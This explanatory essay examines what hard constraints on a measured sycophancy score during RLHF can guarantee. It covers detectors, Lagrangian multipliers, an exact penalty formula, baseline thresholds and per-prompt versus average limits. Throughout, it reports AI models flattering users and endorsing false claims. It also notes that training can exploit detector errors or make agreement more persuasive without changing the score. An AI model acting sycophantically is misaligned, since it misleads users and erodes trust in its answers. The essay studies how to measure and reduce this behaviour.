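# What hard constraints on measured sycophancy during training can and cannot guarantee

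## Sycophancy, its measurement, and what it means to constrain it

A language model is sycophantic when it endorses a user's stated or implied view because the user holds it, at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) point out in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that this behaviour often increases during the stage of training that tunes a model towards answers people prefer. The problem became widely known in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. One remedy is to train the model to be as helpful as possible while keeping its score on a sycophancy test below a set limit. Most of the difficulty is that the score may not accurately reflect how sycophantic the model is.

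### Agreement, praise and comfort

Suppose a user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks the model for its answer. The model replies that the user is brilliant and that 18 − 12 is 5. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and counts two behaviours in the reply, agreement with a false claim and praise. If the user had written 6, the same agreement would have been correct. To tell whether agreement is sycophantic, we therefore need to know whether the claim is true and whether the model can do the subtraction. The paper keeps only questions that the model answers correctly when the prompt contains no opinion, which excludes cases where the model agrees because it doesn't know the answer.

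The distinction also shows up inside the models. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer and colleagues averaged the activations (the internal numbers a network computes as it processes text) over examples with and without the behaviour, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction. When they added the direction for sycophantic agreement to the activations of Qwen3-30B, an open-weight model, it agreed with false claims more often, while praise and warranted agreement changed little. Two smaller models responded similarly. They intervened on finished models rather than during training, but the result suggests that a limit on one kind of sycophancy may do little about another.

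Emotional validation is harder to classify because there is often no fact to check. People bring relationship problems and moral dilemmas to chatbots, and *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) argues for measures that work without a right answer. In *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026) propose three conditions, all necessary for a reply to count as sycophantic. The user must give a cue, such as a belief or a self-image, the reply must shift towards that cue, and the shift must make the reply epistemically worse, for instance by leaving a premise unexamined or dropping a needed correction. Telling a grieving user that grief is understandable meets only the first two conditions. Telling a user that it is brave to stop a prescribed medicine, without mentioning the risk, meets all three.

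The same rule applies when a model changes its answer under pushback. If the user has supplied a good argument, the change can be a rational update, as *BASIL* (2025) notes. Counting how often a model switches its answer does not separate rational updates from sycophancy.

Li and colleagues' rule fits the definition above well because it counts flattery and comfort only where they replace sound judgement. But the third condition still requires someone to make a judgement, and the rule has so far been tried only on a pilot of 48 items. Other researchers define sycophancy differently. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) lists work that counts agreement with false claims, endorsement of the user's side in a personal conflict, support for the user's politics, and failure to question how the user frames a problem. *Sycophancy as Material Failure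 under Pushback Loading* (2026) cites expert ratings in which 94.3% of the experts agreed that AI sycophancy is a problem, but their agreement on individual cases was 0.184 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Anyone who constrains "sycophancy" has therefore already chosen one of several definitions.

### How a reply becomes a score

A sycophancy measurement starts with prompts that contain a planted user belief. The model answers them, a detector assigns each answer a number, and the score is the average of those numbers. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026), a study of models playing characters, uses 4,950 prompts in which a user gives an opinion and invites agreement. A keyword-matching program assigns 1 for agreement, 0.5 for partial agreement and 0 for disagreement. A model that agrees twice, partially agrees once and disagrees once scores 2.5 / 4, or 0.625. This scheme counts agreement whether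 or not the opinion is justified.

Shapira and colleagues avoid that by choosing the prompts. Their agreement score A(x, y) runs from 0 to 1 and records only how strongly a reply y endorses the stance in the prompt x. They then average it over prompts whose stance is false:

S(π) = average of A(x, y), over false-stance prompts x and replies y drawn from π

Here π is the policy, the model treated as a probability distribution over replies to each prompt. All the information about truth comes from the selection of prompts, so the detector only has to recognise agreement. This makes detection easier but excludes subjects where nobody can say which stances are false.

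"Measured sycophancy" means the score that a particular detector gives a model on a particular set of prompts. The detector can be another language model acting as judge, a classifier trained on labelled replies, or a probe, which is a simple function that computes the score from the model's activations. Changing the detector can change the score even when the model stays the same.

A threshold on sycophancy is hard to interpret if raters disagree about which replies are sycophantic or how sycophantic they are. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) criticized research in the area for not evaluating human perception. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), an audit of Google's Gemini models, did use human raters, but there were only five, they were not independent of the author, and they rated 73 replies. They agreed moderately on whether a reply was sycophantic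 and poorly on how sycophantic it was (a mean pairwise kappa of 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Judge models also disagree, and in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a study of AI tutors, their disagreements cluster in replies that mix empathy, hedging and correction. If the human result holds up, the share of sycophantic replies is a more reliable basis for a threshold than the average degree of sycophancy.

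### The training that the constraint modifies

Developers usually tune a model towards preferred answers with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network that gives each reply y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It is fitted so that a larger gap between two scores means a higher probability that people prefer the higher-scoring reply. In the common Bradley–Terry version, that probability is the logistic function of the gap. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the model being tuned, called the policy, so that its replies earn higher scores. If raters tend to favour replies that share the user's stance, the reward model can learn to give those replies higher scores too.

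Pushing for reward alone tends to make the replies worse, as Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, recall in their account of the method. Developers therefore subtract a second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution over replies has moved from that of the base model π₀. It is zero when the two are identical. "Base model" means the model as it stood before this stage of training, which has usually already learned from example answers. The objective is then

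maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

where E is the average over prompts and replies. A larger β makes the KL term cheaper, so training pushes harder towards reward and further from the base model. This is the convention of Shapira and colleagues, and β is accordingly the optimisation strength. Many other papers, including that of Chittepu and colleagues, multiply the KL term by β instead of dividing by it, so a β of 0.1 in their notation is a β of 10 in this one.

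### The constraint and its multiplier

The constrained problem keeps this objective and adds one condition:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀), subject to S(π) ≤ d

The threshold d is in the same units as the score. With a yes-or-no detector, d = 0.05 means that the detector may flag at most one in twenty replies to the planted-belief prompts as sycophantic.

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) set the template in *Safe RLHF*. They trained one model to score helpfulness and a separate "cost model" to score harmfulness, then maximised the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the harmfulness score. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) writes their problem in the same form as above. Later work that follows this template mostly limits harmfulness too. No published training run seems to have constrained sycophancy itself in this way, so the results on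 harmfulness apply to sycophancy only by analogy.

Standard training algorithms maximise a single quantity and have no place for a side condition. The Lagrangian folds the condition into the objective:

L(π, λ) = E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · (S(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0

The number λ is the multiplier. Training alternates between two steps. With λ held still, the algorithm improves the policy on L. Since λ · d is then a constant, this is ordinary RLHF with λ times the sycophancy score taken off the reward. Next, the algorithm measures the score on a fresh batch of replies and adjusts the multiplier:

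new λ = max(0, λ + η · (measured score − d))

where η is a step size. Take d = 0.05 and η = 2. A measured score of 0.25 raises λ by 0.4, and sycophantic replies become more costly in the next round. A score of 0.02 lowers λ by 0.06. If all goes well, λ settles at the value that keeps the score on the threshold, or at zero if the model would have stayed below the threshold anyway.

A fixed penalty is the same method with η = 0. The developer chooses a weight, subtracts that multiple of the score from the reward, and keeps the weight fixed throughout training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) point out in *Position* that a penalty's weight sets a trade-off, whereas a constraint sets a level. A developer who chooses a weight of 0.4 cannot tell from that number how sycophantic the trained model will be. To reach a given level, the developer has to train, measure, change the weight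 and train again. In the paper's example, which required removing half of a network's parameters, this search took seven full training runs, while a constrained method can need only one.

Searching for the right penalty weight can fail altogether, as well as being slow. Ramirez and colleagues construct a small non-convex problem in which every weight below 1 gives a solution that ignores the limit, every weight above 1 gives one that overshoots it and does much worse on the main objective, and no weight gives a solution at the limit. It is less clear how much this matters for language models. *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* (Latham and Moharrami, 2026) studies the KL-regularised problem and shows that, when optimising over policies directly rather than over a network's parameters, a right value of λ exists if some policy does strictly better than the threshold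 requires. A fixed penalty with that weight would then give the same policy as the constraint. Real training adjusts a network's parameters, so this result does not apply to it directly.

A penalty can also apply only when the average exceeds the threshold d. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) subtract the excess multiplied by a fixed weight. They prove that the optimum exceeds d by at most ε if the weight is at least the largest possible reward divided by ε. However, they train with a moderate weight and do not compute the largest possible reward, so the bound does not certify their trained models. Ramirez and colleagues explicitly exempt penalties on violations from their criticism of fixed penalties.

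### What "hard" can mean

Ramirez and colleagues call a requirement hard if the problem states a level that solutions must meet, and soft if a developer turns it into a weighted term. By that definition, the Lagrangian method is a way to solve problems with hard constraints. Work on control and robotics often calls the same method soft. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) classifies Lagrangian methods as soft safety and reserves "hard" for methods that never let the system leave a safe set of states. *FOSP* (2024), on training robots from recorded data, likewise replaces a Lagrangian constraint with what it calls a hard one, because the Lagrangian constraint leaves some chance of violation. These usages do not really contradict each other, since Ramirez and colleagues are describing the problem as written and the control and robotics papers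 are describing what the algorithm achieves.

In the problem above, the quantity kept below the threshold is an average over a distribution of prompts. Latham and Moharrami say that a guarantee of this type does not cover single prompts, single replies or a change in the distribution. Even the "certifiable" method of Pandit and colleagues enforces its limit only in expectation.

A per-prompt constraint has to hold on each prompt separately. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) goes further and requires every reply to meet the limit. In its example, the replies to two prompts score −10 and 5 for harm, and the limit is 0. The average of −2.5 meets the limit, but the second reply is still unsafe. Dai and colleagues also started with a constraint on every reply, but switched to the average because reinforcement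 learning could not readily guarantee the stricter version.

A high-confidence constraint guards against the possibility that the measured average was low by luck. Chittepu and colleagues set aside some of the prompts, train on the rest against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, and compute an upper confidence bound on the average cost over the prompts they set aside. If the bound is too high, the procedure returns no model. Up to the approximations in the statistical test, the chance of returning a model that breaks the limit is at most a figure the developer chooses beforehand, though the limit still applies only to the average.

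Finally, a constraint may have to hold throughout training. The multiplier only reacts after the score has exceeded the limit d, so the policy can violate the limit for a while. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the multiplier with a barrier, a term that pushes the policy back harder as it nears the limit, and shorten the steps so that no update crosses it. They prove that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs satisfies the limit if the starting model does. For sycophancy, this seems the least pressing of the four senses, since a flattering model halfway through training does little harm unless somebody uses it, although Chen and colleagues note that developers may evaluate or deploy such intermediate models.

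### From the threshold to the disposition

Most people want a constraint to produce a model with a non-sycophantic disposition, meaning that it tends not to be sycophantic in any situation, including those that nobody tests or scores. The word "disposition" implies nothing about inner experience. Whether a model that satisfies the threshold also has this disposition depends on four questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others.

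1. Does training bring the measured score down to the threshold and keep it there?
2. Does a bound on the average carry over to single prompts, and to prompts that were not part of the training?
3. Does the score track sycophancy in the text, including after training has pushed against that very score?
4. Does sycophancy in the tested text reflect what the model would do elsewhere?

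## The exact solution: a training constraint that stops sycophancy from rising

In an ICML 2026 paper, Shapira and colleagues derive an exact solution to the constrained problem for an idealised version of RLHF. They set the threshold so that the trained model may agree with a false claim no more often than the base model does. The solution is ordinary training with a penalty on agreement. A formula gives the size of the penalty, which removes the need to search for the multiplier λ. The formula follows from their account of why training makes models more sycophantic.

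### Why training for reward can raise agreement

Suppose training could pick any distribution over replies to a prompt x, with no limits from the network or the algorithm. The policy that maximises reward minus the KL term is then

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y)) / Z

Training multiplies the base model π₀'s probability for each reply by a weight, exp(β · r), which grows exponentially with the reward r. It then divides by Z, the average weight over the base model's replies, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

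A kind of reply becomes more common if its weight is above average. Shapira and colleagues express this as a covariance (their Theorem 1). Training changes the average of any feature of a reply, such as whether it agrees with the user, by the feature's covariance with the weight over the base model's replies, divided by Z. So training raises agreement with false claims if agreeing replies are over-represented among high-reward replies, and lowers it if correcting replies are.

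With a yes-or-no detector the result is simpler (Corollary 2). Let p₁ be the probability that the base model agrees with the false claim in the prompt, and p₀ the probability that it does not. Then define

m₁ = average of exp(β · r) over the base model's agreeing replies

m₀ = average of exp(β · r) over its other replies

After training, the model agrees with probability p₁m₁ / (p₁m₁ + p₀m₀). This is higher than p₁ exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

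The size of the change also depends on the product p₁p₀, which is close to zero if the base model almost always corrects the user. Shapira and colleagues conclude that a base model is largely unaffected if its knowledge stays firm whatever the user believes, but this seems right only for mild training. If the base model agrees 1% of the time, the reward for agreeing is 1 higher than the reward for correcting, and β is 7, the formula gives 92% agreement after training.

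When β is small, comparing m₁ with m₀ amounts to comparing average rewards. When β is large, a few replies with very high rewards can decide the outcome, and Shapira and colleagues give a case where the change reverses direction as β grows. In a variant of their case, correcting replies always earn a reward of 1, while agreeing replies earn 0 nine times out of ten and 5 otherwise. A model that starts out agreeing 30% of the time ends at 29% with β = 0.1 but at 71% with β = 1. Correcting replies have the higher average reward, 1 against 0.5, so a developer who checked only the averages would wrongly expect training at β = 1 to reduce sycophancy.

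### How rater bias reaches the reward

In this account, the reward's tilt towards agreement comes from raters' choices between pairs of replies. Only mixed pairs, in which one reply agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it, are used to measure this tilt, because a choice between two agreeing replies doesn't show whether raters prefer agreement to correction. For each mixed pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing reply. This is 0 if raters split evenly, about 0.41 if 60% prefer agreement and about −0.41 if 40% do. Their measure of rater bias, B, is the average over all mixed pairs.

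If raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, agreeing replies get the higher average reward if and only if B is positive (Theorem 4). The proof also shows that the gap in average reward equals B.

Real preferences need not follow that formula, and Theorem 5 allows for this. The reward gap is at least B − ε / (δ(1 − δ)), where ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted preference probabilities for mixed pairs, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1 and an average error of 2 percentage points, the subtracted term is 0.22. If raters favoured agreement equally in every mixed pair, they would have to choose it a little over 55% of the time for the theorem to guarantee a positive gap.

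B can be negative even when agreement wins most comparisons. Suppose that 90% of agreeing replies beat a correction with probability 0.6, and that the other 10% are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins 54% of the comparisons, yet B is about −0.09 because the rare heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. But B predicts the direction of change only for weak training. At β = 1, the same preferences give m₁ = 1.35 and m₀ = 1, so agreement rises even though B is negative.

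Raters may favour a reply that endorses a mistake because they find it more supportive, even when they don't share the belief. They may also share the misconception and choose the reply that matches their own view. If the second explanation matters much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, as happens when a chat product collects ratings from its users. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but do not test it.

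### The constraint and its multiplier

The constraint limits the trained model's probability of agreeing to at most p₁ on each false-claim prompt separately. Many policies satisfy it, including the base model. Shapira and colleagues choose the one closest in KL divergence to the policy that unconstrained training would produce. This is a projection of the unconstrained policy onto the set of policies that satisfy the constraint.

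The projection solves the same kind of problem as the constrained objective in the previous section. For any policy, reward minus the KL term equals a constant minus 1/β times the policy's KL divergence from the unconstrained optimum. The permitted policy closest to that optimum therefore has the highest value of the original objective among all permitted policies.

To reach it, training subtracts λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with the false claim. This shrinks the weight of each agreeing reply by the factor exp(−βλ) and leaves the other replies alone. Agreement stays at the base rate when the average weights of the two groups are equal, so λ must satisfy exp(−βλ) · m₁ = m₀. Solving for λ gives Theorem 6:

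λ* = max(0, (1/β) · log(m₁ / m₀))

The maximum with zero covers prompts on which training would not have raised agreement anyway. There the constraint changes nothing.

As an illustration, take a prompt on which the base model agrees 30% of the time. Every agreeing reply earns reward 1, every correction earns 0, and β is 2. Then m₁ is e², or about 7.39, and m₀ is 1. Unconstrained training gives

0.3 × 7.39 / (0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.76

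so agreement rises from 30% to 76%. The formula gives λ* = (1/2) · log(7.39) = 1. With that penalty, agreement and correction both earn 0, and the model agrees 30% of the time again. Half the penalty would leave agreement at 54%, and twice the penalty would push it down to about 5%.

Here λ* is 1 at any optimisation strength, because rewards do not vary within a group. Usually λ* depends on the optimisation strength, so a developer who changes that strength has to recompute the penalty. In the earlier case where one agreeing reply in ten gets a reward of 5, for example, λ* is zero at β = 0.1 and about 1.76 at β = 1. When β is small, λ* is close to the gap in average reward, so the penalty roughly cancels the excess reward that the reward model gives for agreement.

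The penalty is the same for every agreeing reply to a prompt, so it does not change the probabilities of agreeing replies relative to one another, or those of corrections relative to one another. This is why the method keeps as much of ordinary training as the constraint allows. Training therefore still shifts the model's agreeing replies towards those the reward model scores highest. If those are the most flattering or persuasive ones, the model can agree in a worse way without agreeing more often, and a yes-or-no detector will not register the difference.

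Shapira and colleagues also describe a version with one multiplier for all prompts, because computing a separate multiplier for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not generalize to new prompts. The single multiplier bounds only the average across prompts.

### What the experiments measured

Theorem 6 holds for any fixed reward, but the penalty is needed only where the reward favours agreement. To measure how often it does, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from SycophancyEval, a public test set that adds user beliefs to its prompts. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer but admits to being unsure. In others, the user challenges an answer the model has already given.

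For each prompt, a model wrote 128 replies, 64 when told to support the user's stance and 64 when told to put accuracy first. Public reward models with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters then scored the replies. The agreeing replies had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer, and larger reward models did no better than smaller ones.

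On most prompts, these reward models give correction a higher average reward than agreement. The overall effect of training depends on both the number of prompts with a reward gap and the size of those gaps. The two instructions may also have produced different styles of reply. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap could reflect higher rewards for an encouraging tone, and they did not control for length or sentiment.

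They then checked whether the gaps predict behaviour, using best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N replies to a prompt and the one with the highest reward becomes the answer. Larger N means stronger optimisation. As N grew, the sycophancy rate rose on prompts where the measured gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. They also compared a Llama 3 model before and after reinforcement learning and found it more sycophantic afterwards over the full set of prompts.

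The best-of-N result is partly circular, because the reward model that measured the gap also picked the winning replies. It is still informative, because the gaps came from replies that one model was instructed to write, while the test used replies that a different model wrote without such instructions. The before-and-after comparison covers one pair of models, so it can't show how often reinforcement learning has this effect.

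None of these experiments trained a model with the penalty, and Shapira and colleagues say that the mitigation part of the paper is theoretical. They expect the penalty to lower sycophancy if the detector is reliable, since training would directly penalize what the detector measures, and they point to an earlier fixed penalty based on a linear probe. They think it matters more whether the model keeps the other benefits of preference training, and that question remains open.

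### What the proof takes for granted

The formula assumes that training reaches the ideal policy for every prompt. In a real network, a penalty that changes the replies to one prompt also changes the replies to others, and training stops before reaching an optimum. The trained model may therefore agree more or less often than the formula predicts.

m₁ and m₀ are also hard to estimate because they are averages of exponentials, which rare replies can dominate. Suppose one agreeing reply in a thousand earns a reward of 10 and the rest earn 0. At β = 1, the rare replies raise m₁ from about 1 to about 23, yet a sample of 64 agreeing replies would contain no such reply 94% of the time. The calculated multiplier would then be far too small. An adaptive multiplier avoids this problem because it responds to the agreement rate that training produces.

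The proof also requires a detector that returns yes or no and is always right. Shapira and colleagues expect any practical detector to be noisy, and training may exploit its errors.

Finally, someone has to know which prompts contain a false claim, and even a curated test set has doubtful cases. For example, one prompt in Shapira and colleagues' paper asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue, and it is hard to say what a correction would be.

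### The base model as the threshold

Requiring the trained model to be no more sycophantic than the base model still allows it to be just as sycophantic. If the base model accepts false claims 60% of the time, a trained model that also accepts them 60% of the time satisfies the constraint. How much the constraint achieves therefore depends on how sycophantic the model is when preference training starts.

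Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured this in three open model families: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). The developers of all three released checkpoints from successive stages of training. Each model is first pretrained only to predict text, then trained on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, or SFT), and then given preference training. The SFT checkpoint is the base model in the terms used so far.

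The study used three tests, each judged by a language model and scored as a percentage. The rebuttal test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user argues for a wrong one. The opinion test measures how often it sides with a view the user has stated. A score of 50% on this test is neutral. The social test averages several measures of replies to people seeking advice, such as whether the reply validates the user or accepts a doubtful premise.

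| Test | Model | Pretrained | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttal | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinion | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
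| Social | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. In every comparison, the SFT checkpoint's score was already at least 92% of the score after preference training. On the rebuttal test, a constraint that held OLMo 3's average at its SFT level would have given 60.5% instead of 63.8%. In the five comparisons where the average did not rise, a constraint on that average would have had no increase to prevent. A per-prompt constraint could still have had an effect there, since scores can rise on some prompts and fall on others without raising the average.

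The largest increase after SFT came in OLMo 3's final stage, which is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check. The model's opinion score rose by 11.7 points in that stage, and a constraint that applied only during preference training would not have covered the increase.

Using the pretrained model as the baseline would not solve the problem, because it would loosen the threshold on the rebuttal test and tighten it on the other two. The threshold could instead be based on human replies. Crowdsourced human replies to the open-ended advice questions validated the user 19.3% of the time, compared with 65% to 84% for the three SFT checkpoints. Human advice isn't necessarily the right standard, but a threshold based on it would at least not depend on how sycophantic the model already is.

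Theorem 6 covers only the base-rate threshold, but the same algebra gives the multiplier for any stricter threshold d on a single prompt:

λ = (1/β) · log[(p₁m₁ / p₀m₀) · (1 − d) / d]

In the illustration above, holding agreement to 5% instead of 30% requires λ = 2.05 instead of 1. The extra penalty pushes the model away from what it did before preference training, rather than offsetting a bias in the reward. λ grows without limit as d approaches zero.

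### Whether preference training is to blame

The results of *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* and *Don't Blame The Preferences* mostly fit together, although their titles suggest a direct conflict. Corollary 2 gives a condition under which agreement rises, and the same condition implies that it falls when correcting replies carry the higher weight. In the table, scores rose in four comparisons, fell in four and stayed the same in one. Yang and colleagues dispute the common view that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but the theorems don't depend on that view.

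They also extracted a "sycophancy direction" from each model's activations and measured how far each training example pointed along it. In all three families, the preferred replies in the preference data pointed further along the direction than the rejected ones, the kind of tilt that Shapira and colleagues describe. The SFT data had a similar average in two of the three families, and the models saw between 7 and 43 times as many SFT examples. This evidence is weaker than the test scores because the direction may partly track tone. The high-scoring datasets include cheerful maths problems about a Mr Johnson taking his children to the pool.

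The study does not test rater bias directly. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports that a judge model chose the better replies for Tülu 3. For much of OLMo 3's preference data, a large model wrote every preferred reply and a small model wrote every rejected one. Yang and colleagues add that frontier models wrote a sizable portion of the SFT answers. Those models had gone through preference training themselves, so human preferences may have entered the SFT data indirectly.

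Blank and colleagues also report a much larger effect of preference training than the table shows. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study initially answered correctly, and then had the user object. OLMo 3's rate of switching to a wrong answer rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after preference training. Tülu 3's rate fell slightly, as it did in the rebuttal test. When they trained OLMo 3 only on the pairs written by the large and the small model, its rate reached 35%. When they swapped the labels, so that the small model's replies counted as better, the rate dropped to 0.6%.

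That swap is strong evidence that preference data can greatly raise or lower sycophancy. But the preference data contained no overt examples of a model giving in to a user's wrong objection, and filtering out suspicious examples barely helped, so the bias did not come from the source Shapira and colleagues propose. Corollary 2 does not depend on what causes a reward gap, so a penalty on the model's own replies could in principle work even when nobody can find the cause in the data.

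The studies also disagree about pretrained models, and differences in how they test them may explain much of this. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 checkpoints from five model lineages and found two behaviours with different origins. Every pretrained model already deferred to a claim placed in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The pretrained models largely did not drop an answer after a bare objection such as "Are you sure?", but every later checkpoint did. Yang and colleagues' rebuttals always name a wrong answer, and half of them come before the question, which may be why their pretrained models scored so high.

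Yao and colleagues also found limits to the protection that Shapira and colleagues expect from firm knowledge. When an objection named an alternative answer, most of the later checkpoints gave up firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. The formula uses p₁, the chance that the model agrees once the user has applied pressure, which can be high even when the model is sure of its answer in isolation. A constraint tied to the pretrained model would therefore allow little agreement with bare objections but more agreement with claims that the user puts in the prompt.

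## What a bound on an average says about single prompts and new prompts

Even if the detector never makes a mistake and training has brought the average score down to the threshold, a user cannot tell how likely the model is to endorse a false claim in a particular prompt. The rate on that prompt can be high even when the average meets the threshold, however much data the developer has. The prompt may also be of a kind that the developer never tested.

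### Compensation between prompts

Take the earlier illustration, in which the base model agrees with a false claim 30% of the time and β is 2, and add a second prompt. On prompt A, agreement earns a reward 1 higher than correction. On prompt B, both earn the same. The threshold is an average agreement rate of 30% over the two prompts, which is the base model's own rate. A shared multiplier λ takes the same amount off the reward for agreement on both prompts, so the trained model agrees with probability

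A: 0.3 · exp(2(1 − λ)) / (0.3 · exp(2(1 − λ)) + 0.7)

B: 0.3 · exp(−2λ) / (0.3 · exp(−2λ) + 0.7)

These average 30% when λ is about 0.60.

| | Agreement on A | Agreement on B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Training without a penalty | 76% | 30% | 53% |
| Shared multiplier of 0.60 | 49% | 11% | 30% |
| Separate multipliers, 1 on A and 0 on B | 30% | 30% | 30% |

With the shared multiplier, the model meets the threshold exactly, yet a user who writes prompt A gets agreement 49% of the time instead of 30%. The drop on B offsets the rise on A. This is also the best solution to the problem as stated, because an average constraint penalizes agreement equally on every prompt and so protects users least where raters most favour flattery and the reward for agreement is highest. If the extra reward on A were 5, agreement would be 60% on A and almost zero on B.

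Sycophancy scores range from 0 to 1, so their average limits how many prompts can have high scores. If the average agreement rate is 5%, then by Markov's inequality at most one prompt in ten can have a rate of 50% or more, and at most one in twenty can produce agreement every time. The average alone can't tighten these limits. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a bound on the mean is compatible with any share of bad prompts below that bound.

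Harmfulness scores have no such floor. In the earlier example from Peng and colleagues, the reply that scored −10 could have offset a second harmful reply as well as the first. They call this offsetting "safety compensation". It is less of a problem for sycophancy scored from 0 to 1 than their harmfulness results might suggest.

### Limits on each prompt

Shapira and colleagues derived a solution that gives each prompt its own multiplier, so low cost on one prompt can't offset a violation on another. But a developer can't compute a multiplier for a prompt that nobody has written yet. Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), a method from Peng and colleagues, instead replaces each reply's cost C with max(C, 0), so a reply well within the limit can't offset another reply's violation. In each batch, RePO trains only for helpfulness on replies within the limit, and trades helpfulness against cost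 on the others, using a weight λ. This weight grows with the average violation, up to a cap set by the developer, and never falls.

Peng and colleagues trained two models this way and compared them with models trained by Safe RLHF, which constrains the average. The second-to-last column uses the cost model that supplied the training signal, and the last column uses a GPT-4 judge on mostly different prompts.

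| Starting model | Training | Average cost (limit 0) | Replies within the limit | Replies the judge rated safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

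The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF is an example of compensation. Its average is far below the limit, yet 23% of its replies exceed it. Peng and colleagues also ran an experiment starting from prompts on which Alpaca-7B already met the average limit, although nearly half of its replies were unsafe. Training with the average constraint did not improve safety further, while RePO reduced the number of unsafe replies. At the end of their supplementary runs, about a third of the replies in each batch were still unsafe under the average constraint, compared with a few under RePO.

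The comparison does not isolate the effect of the per-reply limit. RePO's models also have lower average costs, and its weight on cost can only rise, whereas a Lagrange multiplier falls once the average is below the limit. Some of the gain may therefore come from more pressure on cost. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same average cost. RePO's gains did not reduce helpfulness as measured by the reward model, which scored both RePO models above their starting points and both Safe RLHF models below theirs. But 4% to 9% of RePO's replies still break the limit, which the method formally imposes on every reply.

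RePO would not carry over directly to a yes-or-no sycophancy score. If the score is 0 or 1 and the per-reply limit is 0, max(C, 0) equals C, so the requirement becomes that the model never agrees with a false claim. In the exact solution, enforcing this requires an infinite penalty. To allow agreement on each prompt up to some limit, training has to estimate a rate for every prompt from several replies, and these estimates are noisy. If a model agrees exactly 30% of the time on a prompt, about 45% of eight-reply samples will contain three or more agreeing replies and so appear to break a 30% limit.

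Pandit and colleagues enforce their limit only on average, partly because a limit on every reply would focus training on the single worst violation, which they expect would make it brittle. Later work has mostly looked for a constraint between these two. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, compare whole distributions of harm scores. They want the trained model to be no more likely than the reference model to exceed any given score, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance. They report that their model's replies are less harmful than those from Safe RLHF, including on a test set from a different source, and that its helpfulness is competitive.

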